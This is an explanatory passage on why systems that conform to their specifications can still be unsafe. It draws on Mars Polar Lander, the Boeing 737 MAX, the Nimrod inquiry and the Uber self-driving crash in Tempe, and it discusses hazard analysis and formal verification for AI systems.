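1. At about 1,500 metres, the legs unfolded, and the movement produced a brief false signal in at least one sensor.
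2. The signal lasted for two readings, so the software recorded a touchdown. Nothing in the code later erased this record.
3. At 40 metres, the software checked for sensors that were stuck on. The false signal had ended by then, so the sensor passed.
4. The software now had a healthy sensor and a recorded touchdown, and it shut down the engines.
5. The lander fell and hit the ground at about 22 metres per second, or 50 miles per hour.

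Engineers tested this explanation by unfolding the legs of a similar lander, built for a planned 2001 mission, in a vacuum chamber at Martian temperatures. The longest false signal lasted 26.5 milliseconds in the first test and 25 in the second. A false signal of 20 milliseconds or more always covers two readings, so the engines would have shut down early both times. Another lander with the same software would probably have crashed too. The 2001 project added a line of code to clear the record.

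People often say that the Mars Polar Lander's software met all its requirements, and there is some official support for this. In *Testimony of Thomas Young, Chairman of the Mars Program Independent Assessment Team*, Young told Congress that there was "no software requirement" to clear spurious signals. According to NASA's *Probable Scenario for Mars Polar Lander Mission Loss* (2001), neither the software specification nor the test plans required anyone to verify that the system was immune to such signals.

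But the requirements for the whole system stated that the use of touchdown sensor data "shall not begin until 12 meters above the surface", a height the project later changed to 40 metres. Engineers left this sentence out when they carried the system requirements over into the software specification. They kept the sentence before it, which called for sampling to start before entry to keep the processor load constant.

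The software apparently met every line of its own specification, yet it shut down the engines on the basis of readings taken at about 1,500 metres. The common statement is therefore true of the software specification but false of the system requirements. A defender of the software could argue that it did not "use" the data before 40 metres because it took no action on the data until then. That fits the wording of the requirement but defeats its unstated purpose, which was to protect against false signals.

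### How often is the specification at fault?

Ariane 501 and Mars Polar Lander do not show how common specification errors are. The most often cited count comes from *Out of control* (2003), a booklet by the UK's Health and Safety Executive on failures of industrial control systems. Its analysis dates from the first edition, published in 1995.

HSE assigned a primary cause to each of 34 incidents. It described 12 of them in detail and summarised the other 22. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* gives the results:

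| Primary cause | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Inadequate specification | 44% |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% |
| Design and implementation | 15% |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% |

The 44% is 15 of 34 incidents. Even if HSE had chosen them at random, the true share could plausibly lie anywhere between about 30% and 60%. But HSE chose them as case studies to show that people could have prevented obvious defects, and a missing line in a specification illustrates that better than a part that failed without warning. Assigning each incident one primary cause also hides combinations of causes. SOE, a British society of engineers, notes that a separate HSE analysis of 100 serious incidents almost always found more than one cause.

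The categories are also stages of a project, so an investigator cannot use them to work out how many systems met their specifications. A mistake in implementation, or a part that wears out through poor maintenance, can make a system depart from its specification. But a change after commissioning might introduce either a malfunction or a new specification error. HSE's figures are a good reason to take specification errors seriously, but a poor source for the exact 30% in the invented example.

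Leveson's *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* describes a 1993 study by Robyn Lutz of 387 software errors that engineers had found while integrating and testing the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. Lutz compared the errors that could have endangered the spacecraft with the rest, and found that the two groups tended to arise in different ways. The dangerous errors came most often from gaps between the documented requirements and what the system needed in order to work, and from misunderstandings about how the software would interact with the rest of the system.

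Lutz's study has a comparison group, which HSE's count lacks. This matters because if requirements caused most errors of every kind, their share among the dangerous ones would mean little. Her sample also did not depend on a disaster to reveal the errors. However, testing caught these errors, in two related projects, and the errors that survive testing and cause accidents may be different.

### Leveson's thesis

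Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who specialises in system safety, makes the much stronger claim that almost all software-related accidents, in aerospace and elsewhere, have involved flawed requirements or misunderstandings about what the software should do. In her account, the software did exactly what its designers intended, but that behaviour was unsafe for the system as a whole.

Like Floridi and colleagues, Leveson regards all software errors as design errors. Engineers developed many of their standard methods, such as redundancy, for parts that wear out at random. These methods are much less effective against a program that reliably does the wrong thing. She adds that redundancy can make matters worse, because extra components add complexity.

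Software also lets engineers build systems whose components affect one another in more ways than anyone can anticipate. Leveson calls a loss that results from such interactions, rather than from the failure of a single component, a *system accident*. At Ariane's launch, the reference units shut down as specified and the main computer steered according to the data it received, and together these actions destroyed the rocket. Someone who inspected each component for a fault could miss the problem, because it lay in how the components worked together.

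She supports the thesis with Lutz's study and with five spacecraft accidents, which fit it to different degrees:

| Accident | What went wrong | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Ariane 501, 1996 | Two units shut down, as specified, in flight conditions that their specification left out | Yes |
| SOHO solar observatory, 1998 | Its flight team made errors in changing software and procedures, and then in recovering from an emergency mode; contact returned after four months | Partly |
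| Titan IV launch of a Milstar satellite, 1999 | An engineer entered a wrong constant, and the satellite ended up in a useless orbit | Poorly |
| Mars Climate Orbiter, 1999 | Navigators received thruster data in English units, and the spacecraft entered the atmosphere too low | Disputed |
| Mars Polar Lander, probably, 1999 | The software kept a false touchdown signal | Mostly |

The Titan case is the clearest difficulty. The wrong constant was entered by mistake, so it is hard to say that the software performed as its designers intended. Leveson also identifies wider failings in the project, which explain why the mistake survived. The independent testers worked with default values instead of the flight constants, and nobody was responsible for following up when the software reported, on the launch pad, that the rocket was not turning with the Earth.

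Accounts of the Climate Orbiter accident differ on whether the specification required metric units. Young told Congress that the builder, Lockheed Martin, had supplied data in English units instead of the specified metric ones. The developers also said that the interface specification required metric units. They had adapted an equation from an earlier mission and overlooked a conversion factor of 4.45 buried in it. By these accounts, the software departed from its specification. But the space writer James Oberg claimed that JPL had never specified the units, in which case the specification was incomplete. Leveson reports both versions.

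Even Mars Polar Lander fits Leveson's thesis only with some care. Its programmers may have got the behaviour they intended, but the people who wrote the system requirements had meant the software to ignore early signals, and JPL concluded that it "did not behave in the manner intended". The thesis is more convincing as a claim about flawed requirements, including those that get lost between documents, than as a claim that the software always did what its designers wanted.

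### Selection and testing

Five accidents are a small sample, and Leveson chose accidents that involved software and had detailed reports. She also found that several investigations implicated the software without closely examining how the errors arose, so she sometimes had to rely on outside accounts. Her sample can show that a pattern exists, but not that it holds for "almost all" accidents.

There is still good reason to expect something like her pattern in heavily tested systems, because verification catches departures from a specification but usually misses errors in the specification itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project begins with 100 coding errors and 10 specification errors. Testing finds 95 of the coding errors and happens to find two of the specification errors. That leaves five coding errors and eight specification errors, so most of the remaining errors are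 in the specification even though coding errors were originally ten times as common.

By the same reasoning, the thesis applies less to software that was hardly tested. Most of the coding errors will still be there, and the accidents may well be ordinary malfunctions. An investigator therefore shouldn't apply a proportion from spacecraft to a cheap consumer device without asking how thoroughly the device was tested.

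### The problem of hindsight

Once people know how something turned out, they tend to think it was easier to predict than it was. Psychologists call this *hindsight bias*. It affects counts of accident causes because, after any accident, someone can write a requirement that would have prevented it. For the Titan launch, it might be "The system must reject an implausible constant." For the shop door whose belt snapped, it might be "The door must open even if its belt breaks." If every such sentence counts as a missing requirement, every accident has one, and Leveson's thesis would be true only because no accident could contradict it.

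The cause people name also depends on where they look. The Ariane board blamed specification and design errors in the software. Le Lann (1996), in *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, accepted the board's sequence of events but argued that the real causes lay in how the project had captured the system's requirements, not in software errors of either kind. A tally of causes would therefore record the same explosion differently depending on which account it used.

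A fairer test would be to check whether the system departed from the documents as they stood before the accident. If it did not, investigators would then check whether people had enough information at the time to notice what was missing. Both Ariane 501 and Mars Polar Lander count as specification errors under this test. Ariane's engineers had the trajectory data and agreed to leave them out of the specification. The lander's engineers had a written requirement that could have prevented the shutdown, and a test on 16 June 1997 had shown that unfolding the legs produced false signals. Two weeks later, the team reviewed the touchdown code without the engineer responsible for the sensors.

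The team had another chance to find the fault in June 1998, when they unfolded the legs with the touchdown software running, but a wiring error blocked the sensors' signals. Technicians corrected the wiring and checked that the sensors responded to a push on the footpads, but they did not repeat the leg test. No one found the fault until an engineer testing the 2001 lander pressed a touchdown button too early, let go, and was surprised to see the engines shut down prematurely.

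Finding an error in a specification or design after an accident doesn't prove that it caused the accident. The lander's investigators also found that the software meant to switch to a backup receiver would never do so if the first receiver failed during the descent. This was a serious error that several reviews had missed, but the board thought it unlikely that the receiver had failed. Close inspection of a complex system often turns up such errors, whether or not the system has crashed. To connect one to an accident, investigators need evidence like Ariane's recovered memories or the tests of the lander's legs.

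People had imagined the lander's failure before it happened, although in hindsight it is also tempting to think that somebody only needed to imagine it. After the loss of the Climate Orbiter, JPL assembled more than 50 senior experts to work out how the landing might go wrong, and their analysis included a premature touchdown signal. The experts had no concerns after Lockheed Martin described how it had designed and tested the software.

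## When does conformance count as evidence of safety?

If engineers have good evidence that a specification is safe, then showing that a system conforms to it is good evidence that the system is safe too. Air passengers rely on much the same reasoning every day. So did the experts who felt reassured when they heard how Lockheed Martin had designed and tested the Mars lander's software, and their reaction was reasonable even though it was mistaken.

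### The case for conformance

Suppose a company runs 5,000 lifts built to the same specification. Its engineers listed the ways a lift can hurt someone and wrote a requirement to prevent each one. An outside firm checked their work. The lifts have run for ten years without a serious injury, and the company installs one more.

In terms of Jackson's formula, the hazard analysis makes it less likely that R left out a danger. The outside firm has checked whether R follows from E and S. Ten years of service have tested E, because a false assumption about cables or passengers would probably have hurt somebody by now. Conformance makes this evidence apply to the new lift, since a controller that departed from S would make it a different machine from the one with the ten-year record.

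Suppose the engineers are 99% confident that a lift meeting the specification is acceptably safe in this kind of building, and 98% confident that the new lift meets it. They can then be at least 97% confident that the new lift is acceptably safe. If they were only 50% confident that a lift meeting the specification is safe, even a perfect check of the new lift would leave them only 50% confident in its safety.

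American aviation law works similarly. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an aircraft design once. An individual aircraft then qualifies for its own certificate if it conforms to the approved design and is in a condition for safe operation, so nobody has to repeat years of flight tests on each one. The design itself must comply with FAA regulations. This is also a kind of conformance, with the regulations as the specification, and regulations can leave out a hazard too.

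### Two standards for cars

The car industry has separate international standards for harm from malfunctions and harm from functions that work as intended. ISO 26262, first published in 2011, covers malfunctions in a car's electrical and electronic systems. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could injure people, how often the car is in a situation where the hazard could cause harm, and how easily the driver could keep control. Hazards with the worst combined ratings require the strictest development and testing.

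ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers harm that arises without a malfunction, because a sensor or algorithm has limits or because people misuse the system in a foreseeable way. Suppose a car brakes hard on a motorway with nothing in front of it, and the car behind runs into it. The hazard falls under ISO 26262 if a short circuit applied the brakes, but under ISO 21448 if the radar picked up an overhead sign and the software treated it as an obstacle, as specified.

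A builder who cites only ISO 26262 after the second accident has given very little evidence that the system was safe. ISO 21448 is harder to satisfy because engineers have to search for dangerous situations nobody has thought of yet. They can't know when they have found them all, so they have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

ISO 26262 also depends on engineers' estimates of how easily drivers can regain control. If engineers overestimate this, they will rate the hazard too low and may leave out a safeguard. Boeing made this kind of mistake with airline pilots.

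### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX appeared to meet the conditions under which conformance counts as evidence of safety. Boeing had analysed its hazards, the FAA had reviewed the design, and earlier 737s had been flying for half a century. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. The crashes killed all 346 people on board. In April 2019 Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, told reporters that the company had followed exactly the steps in its design and certification processes that consistently produce safe aircraft.

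On both flights, software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the nose down. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) explains why Boeing added it. In 2011, under pressure from a new Airbus model, Boeing decided to update the 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. The new engines were too big for the old position under the wings, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher. This changed how the aircraft handled at a high *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that angle is too large, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls. In one test manoeuvre, pilots who pulled back on the control column felt the resistance slacken, but FAA rules require a smooth transition. Small vanes on the wings did not solve the problem,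 so Boeing added MCAS.

MCAS worked as follows:

1. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose. MCAS used only one of them on any flight and switched sides for the next flight.
2. If that sensor gave a high reading while the flaps were up, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, an adjustable surface at the tail, to push the nose down.
3. If the reading stayed high after the pilots had corrected this, MCAS could push the nose down again.
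4. The pilots could stop it by using two switches that cut the electrical power to the stabilizer.

On both fatal flights, the sensor in use malfunctioned and gave falsely high readings. MCAS responded to the readings as its logic specified, activating more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight and four times on the Ethiopian one.

### How MCAS gained authority

Boeing originally designed MCAS to operate only at higher speeds, in conditions that airline flights rarely meet, and to move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, a year before certification, test pilots found that the aircraft was not handling well near a stall at lower speeds. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing then extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The original design also required a high G-force before MCAS could act. The Seattle Times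 reported in 2019 that the low-speed version dropped this requirement, so a single faulty sensor could activate MCAS.

Boeing had used an earlier MCAS on the KC-46, a US Air Force refuelling tanker. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, write that Boeing presented the tanker's successful record to regulators as sufficient evidence for the MAX. The two versions differed in several ways:

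| | KC-46 tanker | 737 MAX, as certified |
|---|---|---|
| Angle-of-attack sensors in use | At least two | One |
| Activations | One at a time, without repeating | Repeated while the reading stayed high |
| Power to push the nose down | Limited | Up to 2.5 degrees of stabilizer movement each time |
| Effect of pulling back on the controls | Turned MCAS off | Did not turn it off |

Every difference made a false reading more dangerous on the MAX, so the tanker's record was evidence for a different specification, even though the function had the same name on both aircraft.

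### The assumption about pilots

FAA guidance says that no single failure should be able to cause a catastrophe. Boeing could therefore justify a single sensor only if a false activation would not be catastrophic. It classified the hazard as "Major", too low a rating to require a second sensor. That rating depended on pilots reacting correctly and quickly. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* gives the assumed reaction time as three seconds, but the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) gives four. The single sensor was therefore acceptable as long as this environment assumption about pilots was true.

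Boeing had some evidence against that assumption. In a 2012 simulator session, one of its own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and found the result "catastrophic". In its internal record of the test, Boeing also noted that a typical reaction took about four seconds. The company did not share the slow result with the FAA, and no rule specifically required it to. The session showed that a slow response could destroy the aircraft, although one pilot's result cannot show how often airline pilots would be slow. The "Major" rating was therefore justified only if such responses were very unlikely.

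The tests were also easier than the real event. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) pointed out in September 2019 that Boeing's simulations had moved the stabilizer without reproducing the false sensor reading, so they left out the alarms it triggered. On the Lion Air flight, the control column shook and the speed and altitude displays were wrong while the pilots tried to work out why the nose kept dropping.

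Some Boeing engineers had asked about these dangers. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found a December 2015 email in which an engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016 another employee asked what would happen with a faulty reading, and a colleague replied, wrongly, that MCAS would shut down immediately. That month, after a test pilot had struggled with repeated activations, an engineer wrote that he did not think this was a safety issue, except that a pilot fighting MCAS could end up with the stabilizer badly out of position. Boeing later told the committee that its experts and pilots had considered repeated activation and concluded that crews could manage it with well-understood techniques.

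Airline crews had not heard of MCAS. On 30 March 2016, about three hours after the programme's leaders approved the more powerful version, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the flight manual. The official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the committee could not establish whether the pilot did. Muilenburg defended the omission by saying that manuals should contain only what pilots need to fly the aircraft. But Boeing was relying on pilots to recognise and stop a fault, and the omitted information would have helped them do so.

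### What the FAA reviewed

Whether a specification has passed independent review depends on what the reviewers saw. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 737 MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing, whose employees did the work on the regulator's behalf. FAA staff wrote 88 issue papers on features of the MAX that needed special attention, but none on MCAS. An international panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, found that separate groups had received information about MCAS in fragments, and that Boeing had not updated some certification documents to describe the low-speed version.

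Boeing says it did not hide MCAS. In a letter to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, it wrote that its employees had repeatedly told regulators about the system and called it "new". The committee accepted that Boeing had provided information but objected to how it did so. According to minutes of a 2013 meeting, employees worried that emphasising a new function could have a "greater certification and training impact", and they decided to describe MCAS externally as an addition to an existing system that adjusts the stabilizer. Boeing wanted existing 737 pilots to switch to the MAX without simulator training.

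FAA managers could also overrule their own reviewers. In January 2017 an expert panel found that the protection of the MAX's rudder cable against flying engine fragments did not meet the minimum level of safety in the regulations. Management ruled that the design complied, against the advice of at least 18 FAA officials. The rudder cable played no part in either crash, but the dispute shows that people with access to the same design can disagree about whether it complies.

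### Compliant and unsafe

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA reviewed its certification of MCAS. A draft of the review found gaps in what Boeing had told the agency but no "noncompliances". AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters* quotes Peter DeFazio, chairman of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, as saying "it was compliant and people died." The committee called two fatal crashes of a compliant aircraft "clear evidence" that the regulatory system was fundamentally flawed.

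Whether MCAS conformed depends on the standard one uses:

| Compared with | Did MCAS conform? |
|---|---|
| Its detailed logic | Yes, it responded to the sensor reading as specified |
| Boeing's own design requirements | No, according to the House committee |
| FAA regulations | Yes, according to the FAA's draft review |

The second row refers to Boeing's requirements that MCAS should not interfere with recovery from a dive or have any "objectionable interaction" with the pilots' flying. Boeing could reply that its engineers wrote these requirements assuming accurate sensor readings. Even so, the requirements described what MCAS had to avoid far better than its detailed logic did. As with Mars Polar Lander, "it behaved as designed" was true of the detailed specification but false of a more general one.

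The third row is also open to dispute. If a false activation was in fact catastrophic, then a design that let one sensor cause it conflicted with the FAA's guidance on single failures, so one could argue that the MAX only appeared compliant because Boeing had underrated the hazard. If the rules allowed a dangerous design, Congress or the FAA needs to change them, but if the design broke the rules and nobody noticed, the FAA needs better information and more independent staff. The committee's evidence supports both reforms, and calling the aircraft compliant makes it easy to overlook the second.

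### Where the investigations differ

Indonesia's investigators attributed the Lion Air crash to a combination of causes, including a misaligned sensor, pilots' training and reporting, and failures of design and oversight (Bellamy, 2019). They judged the design and certification of MCAS "inadequate", according to HeraldNet's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*. The day before the crash, another crew faced the same fault in the same aircraft and landed safely after a third pilot in the cockpit told them to use the cutout switches. Their captain did not record this in the maintenance log, so the next crew did not learn of it.

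Muilenburg praised the Indonesian investigation. World of Aviation reports Boeing's statement that MCAS would in future compare both sensors.

In their final report, published in December 2022, Ethiopian investigators blamed MCAS and said that it had made the aircraft unrecoverable. The NTSB agreed that MCAS was part of the probable cause, but argued that the crew could have recovered by following the procedures available at the time. The Ethiopian investigators attributed the sensor's failure to an electrical fault from production, whereas the NTSB attributed it to an impact, most likely with a bird.

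Democratic staff wrote the House report, and the committee's Republicans called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*.

The earlier Lion Air crew's success supports the NTSB's view that recovery was possible. But Boeing's hazard rating required pilots to recover almost every time, and two of these three crews did not. So even if the NTSB is right about what the Ethiopian crew could have done, that does not make the specification safe.

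### What a service record can prove

In the case for conformance, a long record without accidents is the evidence that depends least on anyone's judgement, and its strength can be calculated. If accidents happen independently and at a constant rate of *r* per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is about e^(−*rn*), which falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. After *n* miles without an accident, the 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore about 3/*n*. If the true rate were higher, the chance of at least one accident in those miles would have been more than 95%.

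Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock applied this to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the RAND Corporation. The United States had about 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its cars' death rate was no higher, a company would need to drive them about 275 million miles without a death (3 ÷ 0.0000000109). A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

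Even a good system would often fail this test. A car as safe as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of completing the 275 million miles without a death, and a car twice as safe would have a 22% chance. If one death occurred, the company would need about 435 million miles in total to pass. Companies such as Waymo therefore also compare less serious crashes, which happen often enough to allow conclusions from fewer miles.

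The formula assumes a constant rate, so the system and its surroundings must not change in ways that affect that rate. A software update creates a new specification, and miles driven before the update count only if the builder can show that the change doesn't affect the risk. Boeing could learn very little from decades of flights by earlier 737s about a function those aircraft did not have.

An accident can also sharply reduce confidence in a safety analysis. Suppose engineers are 99% sure of their analysis, which puts the rate of a certain kind of crash at one in a billion flights. They allow a 1% chance that the analysis is wrong and the true rate is one in a million. The fleet then has one such crash in its first 100,000 flights. This is about 900 times as likely if the analysis is wrong, so the engineers should now be about 90% sure that it is. If the builder then proves that the aircraft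 conformed to its design, the engineers should be even surer, because this rules out a defect in that one aircraft as the cause.

### Safety cases and the Nimrod

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It begins with a general claim, such as that an aircraft is safe for patrols at sea. More specific claims support it, such as that leaking fuel cannot reach a hot surface, and each needs its own evidence. Test results showing that a valve conforms to its specification might support the fuel claim, but the author has to explain how.

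A safety case can also create false confidence. On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that escaped fuel had probably ignited on a hot-air duct. BAE Systems had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft for the Ministry of Defence between 2001 and 2005. Haddon-Cave thought a careful safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss.

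He found that the people involved had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was "safe anyway", because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They therefore treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm what they already believed. BAE Systems left more than 40% of the hazards open and more than 30% unclassified, and did not make this clear to its customer when it presented the work as complete. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the sign-off without reading BAE's reports.

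The long service record did not show that the hazard was absent. The design features that made the fire possible dated from about 1969, 1979 and 1989, so the danger had been present for years before it killed anyone. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases", so that their writers would look for dangers instead of arguing for a conclusion they had already reached.

### Starting from unsafe actions

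Many methods of hazard analysis begin by asking which components could fail, which Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, considers inadequate for modern systems. She and John Thomas developed an alternative called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which begins with the harm. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, describe four steps:

1. Analysts decide which losses they want to prevent, which hazards could lead to them, and which parts of the system they can control.
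2. They draw a diagram of who or what controls each process, and what feedback each controller receives. A controller can be a program, a person or an organisation.
3. They look for *unsafe control actions*, which are actions or omissions that would create a hazard in a particular context.
4. They work out how each unsafe action could come about, and write requirements to prevent it.

Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, lists four ways in which control can go wrong. Applied to MCAS, they suggest the following:

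| Type of error | Example |
|---|---|
| A necessary action is missing | The aircraft is about to stall, and MCAS does not push the nose down |
| The action is unsafe in the circumstances | The angle of attack is normal, and MCAS pushes the nose down |
| The timing is wrong | MCAS pushes the nose down while the pilots are pulling out of a dive |
| The action lasts too long or stops too soon | MCAS keeps pushing after the risk of a stall has passed |

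In the fourth step, analysts would ask what could make MCAS push the nose down at a normal angle of attack. Even if they considered MCAS itself reliable, they would find that one falsely high reading is enough.

Such a table is easy to fill in after two crashes, but at least some of the right questions did not require hindsight, because Boeing's engineers had asked about false readings and repeated activations before certification. No requirement followed from their questions, and STPA can produce one only if managers act on the results.

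Rismani and colleagues tried STPA on three kinds of AI system: a linear model that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, a learning system that controls insulin doses, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. The main steps worked for all three after the analysts adapted them. For the insulin system, giving a dose while the patient's blood sugar is already falling might be an unsafe control action. For an image generator, people may disagree about what counts as a loss. STPA lets analysts include losses other than injury and damage, but they still have to decide whose values to consider. The three case studies show that people can use STPA on AI, but they don't measure how many hazards it misses.

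The method also draws attention to how an AI system's outputs will be used. Kroll and colleagues describe an American model that selected patients for extra medical care. Its developers used past spending as a measure of how ill people were. Because less is spent on Black patients with the same conditions, the model underestimated their needs. Even perfect predictions of spending would not have corrected this. Kroll and colleagues therefore regard benchmark scores, including those for fairness and safety, as facts about a component that do not establish that the whole system is safe. A score can still support a safety case if the builder can explain which hazard it concerns and why the test resembles the conditions of use.

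### Proving that an AI system is safe

Some researchers hope to replace part of this judgement with mathematics. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes that developers of powerful AI systems provide three things. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

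This closely resembles Jackson's formula. The world model is E, the system's behaviour takes the place of S, and what they call a safety specification is R, because it concerns effects in the world. Their proposal therefore aims to prove more than the program proofs that Smith criticised, which only compared S with the program. For an insulin controller, the world model might be equations for how bodies respond to insulin, and the verifier might prove that the chance of dangerously low blood sugar stays below one in a million per day.

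The proof would still depend on the equations. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs give strong guarantees about symbols but not about the world. He thinks the AI dangers people worry about most involve systems, such as human bodies and societies, that are far too complicated to model well enough, and that nobody could collect detailed enough data about their current state.

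A world model can be useful without being exact. If it allows for a wide range of responses to insulin, the proof covers every patient within that range, and a monitor can switch control to a simpler device when a patient's readings fall outside it. But the wider the range, the harder it is to prove that any useful dose is safe. And a factor missing from the model, such as another drug the patient takes, may not show up in the readings until it is too late.

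Proofs therefore seem most promising for AI systems with a narrow task and surroundings that engineers can measure. Dickson's objection is much stronger for a general-purpose assistant, because the world model would have to predict what millions of people do with the assistant's answers. A proof about one part of such a system could still be valuable, for example a proof that it cannot send data outside a certain network.

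### What must accompany the claim

A builder who offers conformance as evidence of safety after an accident should also be able to provide:

- the exact version of the specification, and logs or tests showing that the system met it during the accident;
- the hazard analysis behind the specification, including the hazards that engineers rated as minor and their reasons;
- the environment assumptions, including those about operators and bystanders, with evidence that they suited the conditions of use and were true at the time;
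- the names of the reviewers, what they had access to, who paid them, and any objections that managers overruled;
- the service record of the same version in similar conditions, with the total distance or hours and every serious incident;
- an account of what the system does when a sensor fails, a person reacts slowly or another assumption turns out to be false.

The builder should have written most of this down before the accident. If the company first states an assumption in a press statement afterwards, operators could not have used it to learn the system's limits, and nobody outside the company had a chance to question it.

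## How do investigators judge automated driving that worked as built?

When a car hits someone and its logs show no malfunction, investigators still have to decide whether the builder should have designed it differently. In the United States, two federal bodies do most of this work. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicles and can seek a recall if it finds a safety defect. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) determines the probable causes of crashes and recommends changes, but it cannot force anyone to make them.

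Their reports on automated driving rely mainly on four yardsticks:

- *A feasible alternative design.* Could the builder have used a design that would have prevented the crash? A product that already does so is good evidence.
- *A careful human driver.* Would an attentive person in the same place have avoided the crash?
- *Foreseeable misuse.* Should the builder have expected people to use the system wrongly, and did it do enough to stop them?
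- *The operational design domain.* This is the set of conditions for which the builder made the system, such as certain roads, speeds and weather. If the car was outside them, why did the system still work there?

The standards can lead to different conclusions. A car that reacts faster than any human compares well with a careful driver, even if an inexpensive extra sensor would have prevented the crash.

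### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system reported no failures during the trip and held back from emergency braking "in accordance with its design".

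The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 350 feet away, but it never recognised her as a pedestrian:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
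| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the software recognises an emergency but suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | An alert sounds, and the software plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | | The operator turns the steering wheel |

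Each time the software reclassified the woman, it discarded the record of where she had been. Without that record it could not calculate how she was moving, so it either treated her as stationary or predicted that she would move as objects of her new class usually do. A vehicle or bicycle in the left lane, for example, usually continues along that lane. She was walking across the road the whole time, but the software did not detect this.

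Recognising her as a pedestrian might not have been enough. By default, the software did not predict that pedestrians would cross away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only from the movements of someone it had steadily classified as a pedestrian. In Jackson's terms, E included the false assumption that people cross at crosswalks. Uber had good reason to know this was false, because its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators had occasionally seen people crossing elsewhere, and the company trained those operators to deal with jaywalkers.

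### One second without braking

Uber had limited how hard the software could brake, to 7 metres per second squared, and how quickly the braking could build up, to 5 metres per second cubed. If avoiding a collision required more than this, the software suppressed braking for one second, without alerting the operator, while it checked whether the danger was real. Uber said it wanted to avoid violent manoeuvres after false alarms.

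After the one-second delay, the software braked as hard as its limits allowed, but only if this would prevent the collision. If the collision could no longer be avoided, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, even though hard braking could have made the crash less severe. The NTSB concluded that this design increased the risk of testing on public roads.

Removing the one-second suppression of braking, the best-known detail of the crash, would not have achieved much on its own. Under Uber's limits, braking took 1.4 seconds to reach full strength (7 ÷ 5), and only 1.2 seconds remained before impact. A rough calculation suggests that the car would have hit the woman at about 35 miles per hour instead of 39. The larger problem was that the software took more than four seconds to determine that she was crossing the car's path.

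### Was there a feasible alternative?

The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Uber's system switched this off whenever it was controlling the car. Both companies said the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and that the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's.

Volvo simulated the crash with its own system active, using 20 variations of the woman's speed and direction. In 17 of them, braking delayed the car long enough for her to walk out of its way. In the other three, the car hit her at less than 10 miles per hour. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but a British research organisation, Thatcham Research, also tested a standard Volvo with a moving dummy and a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed substantially before hitting it.

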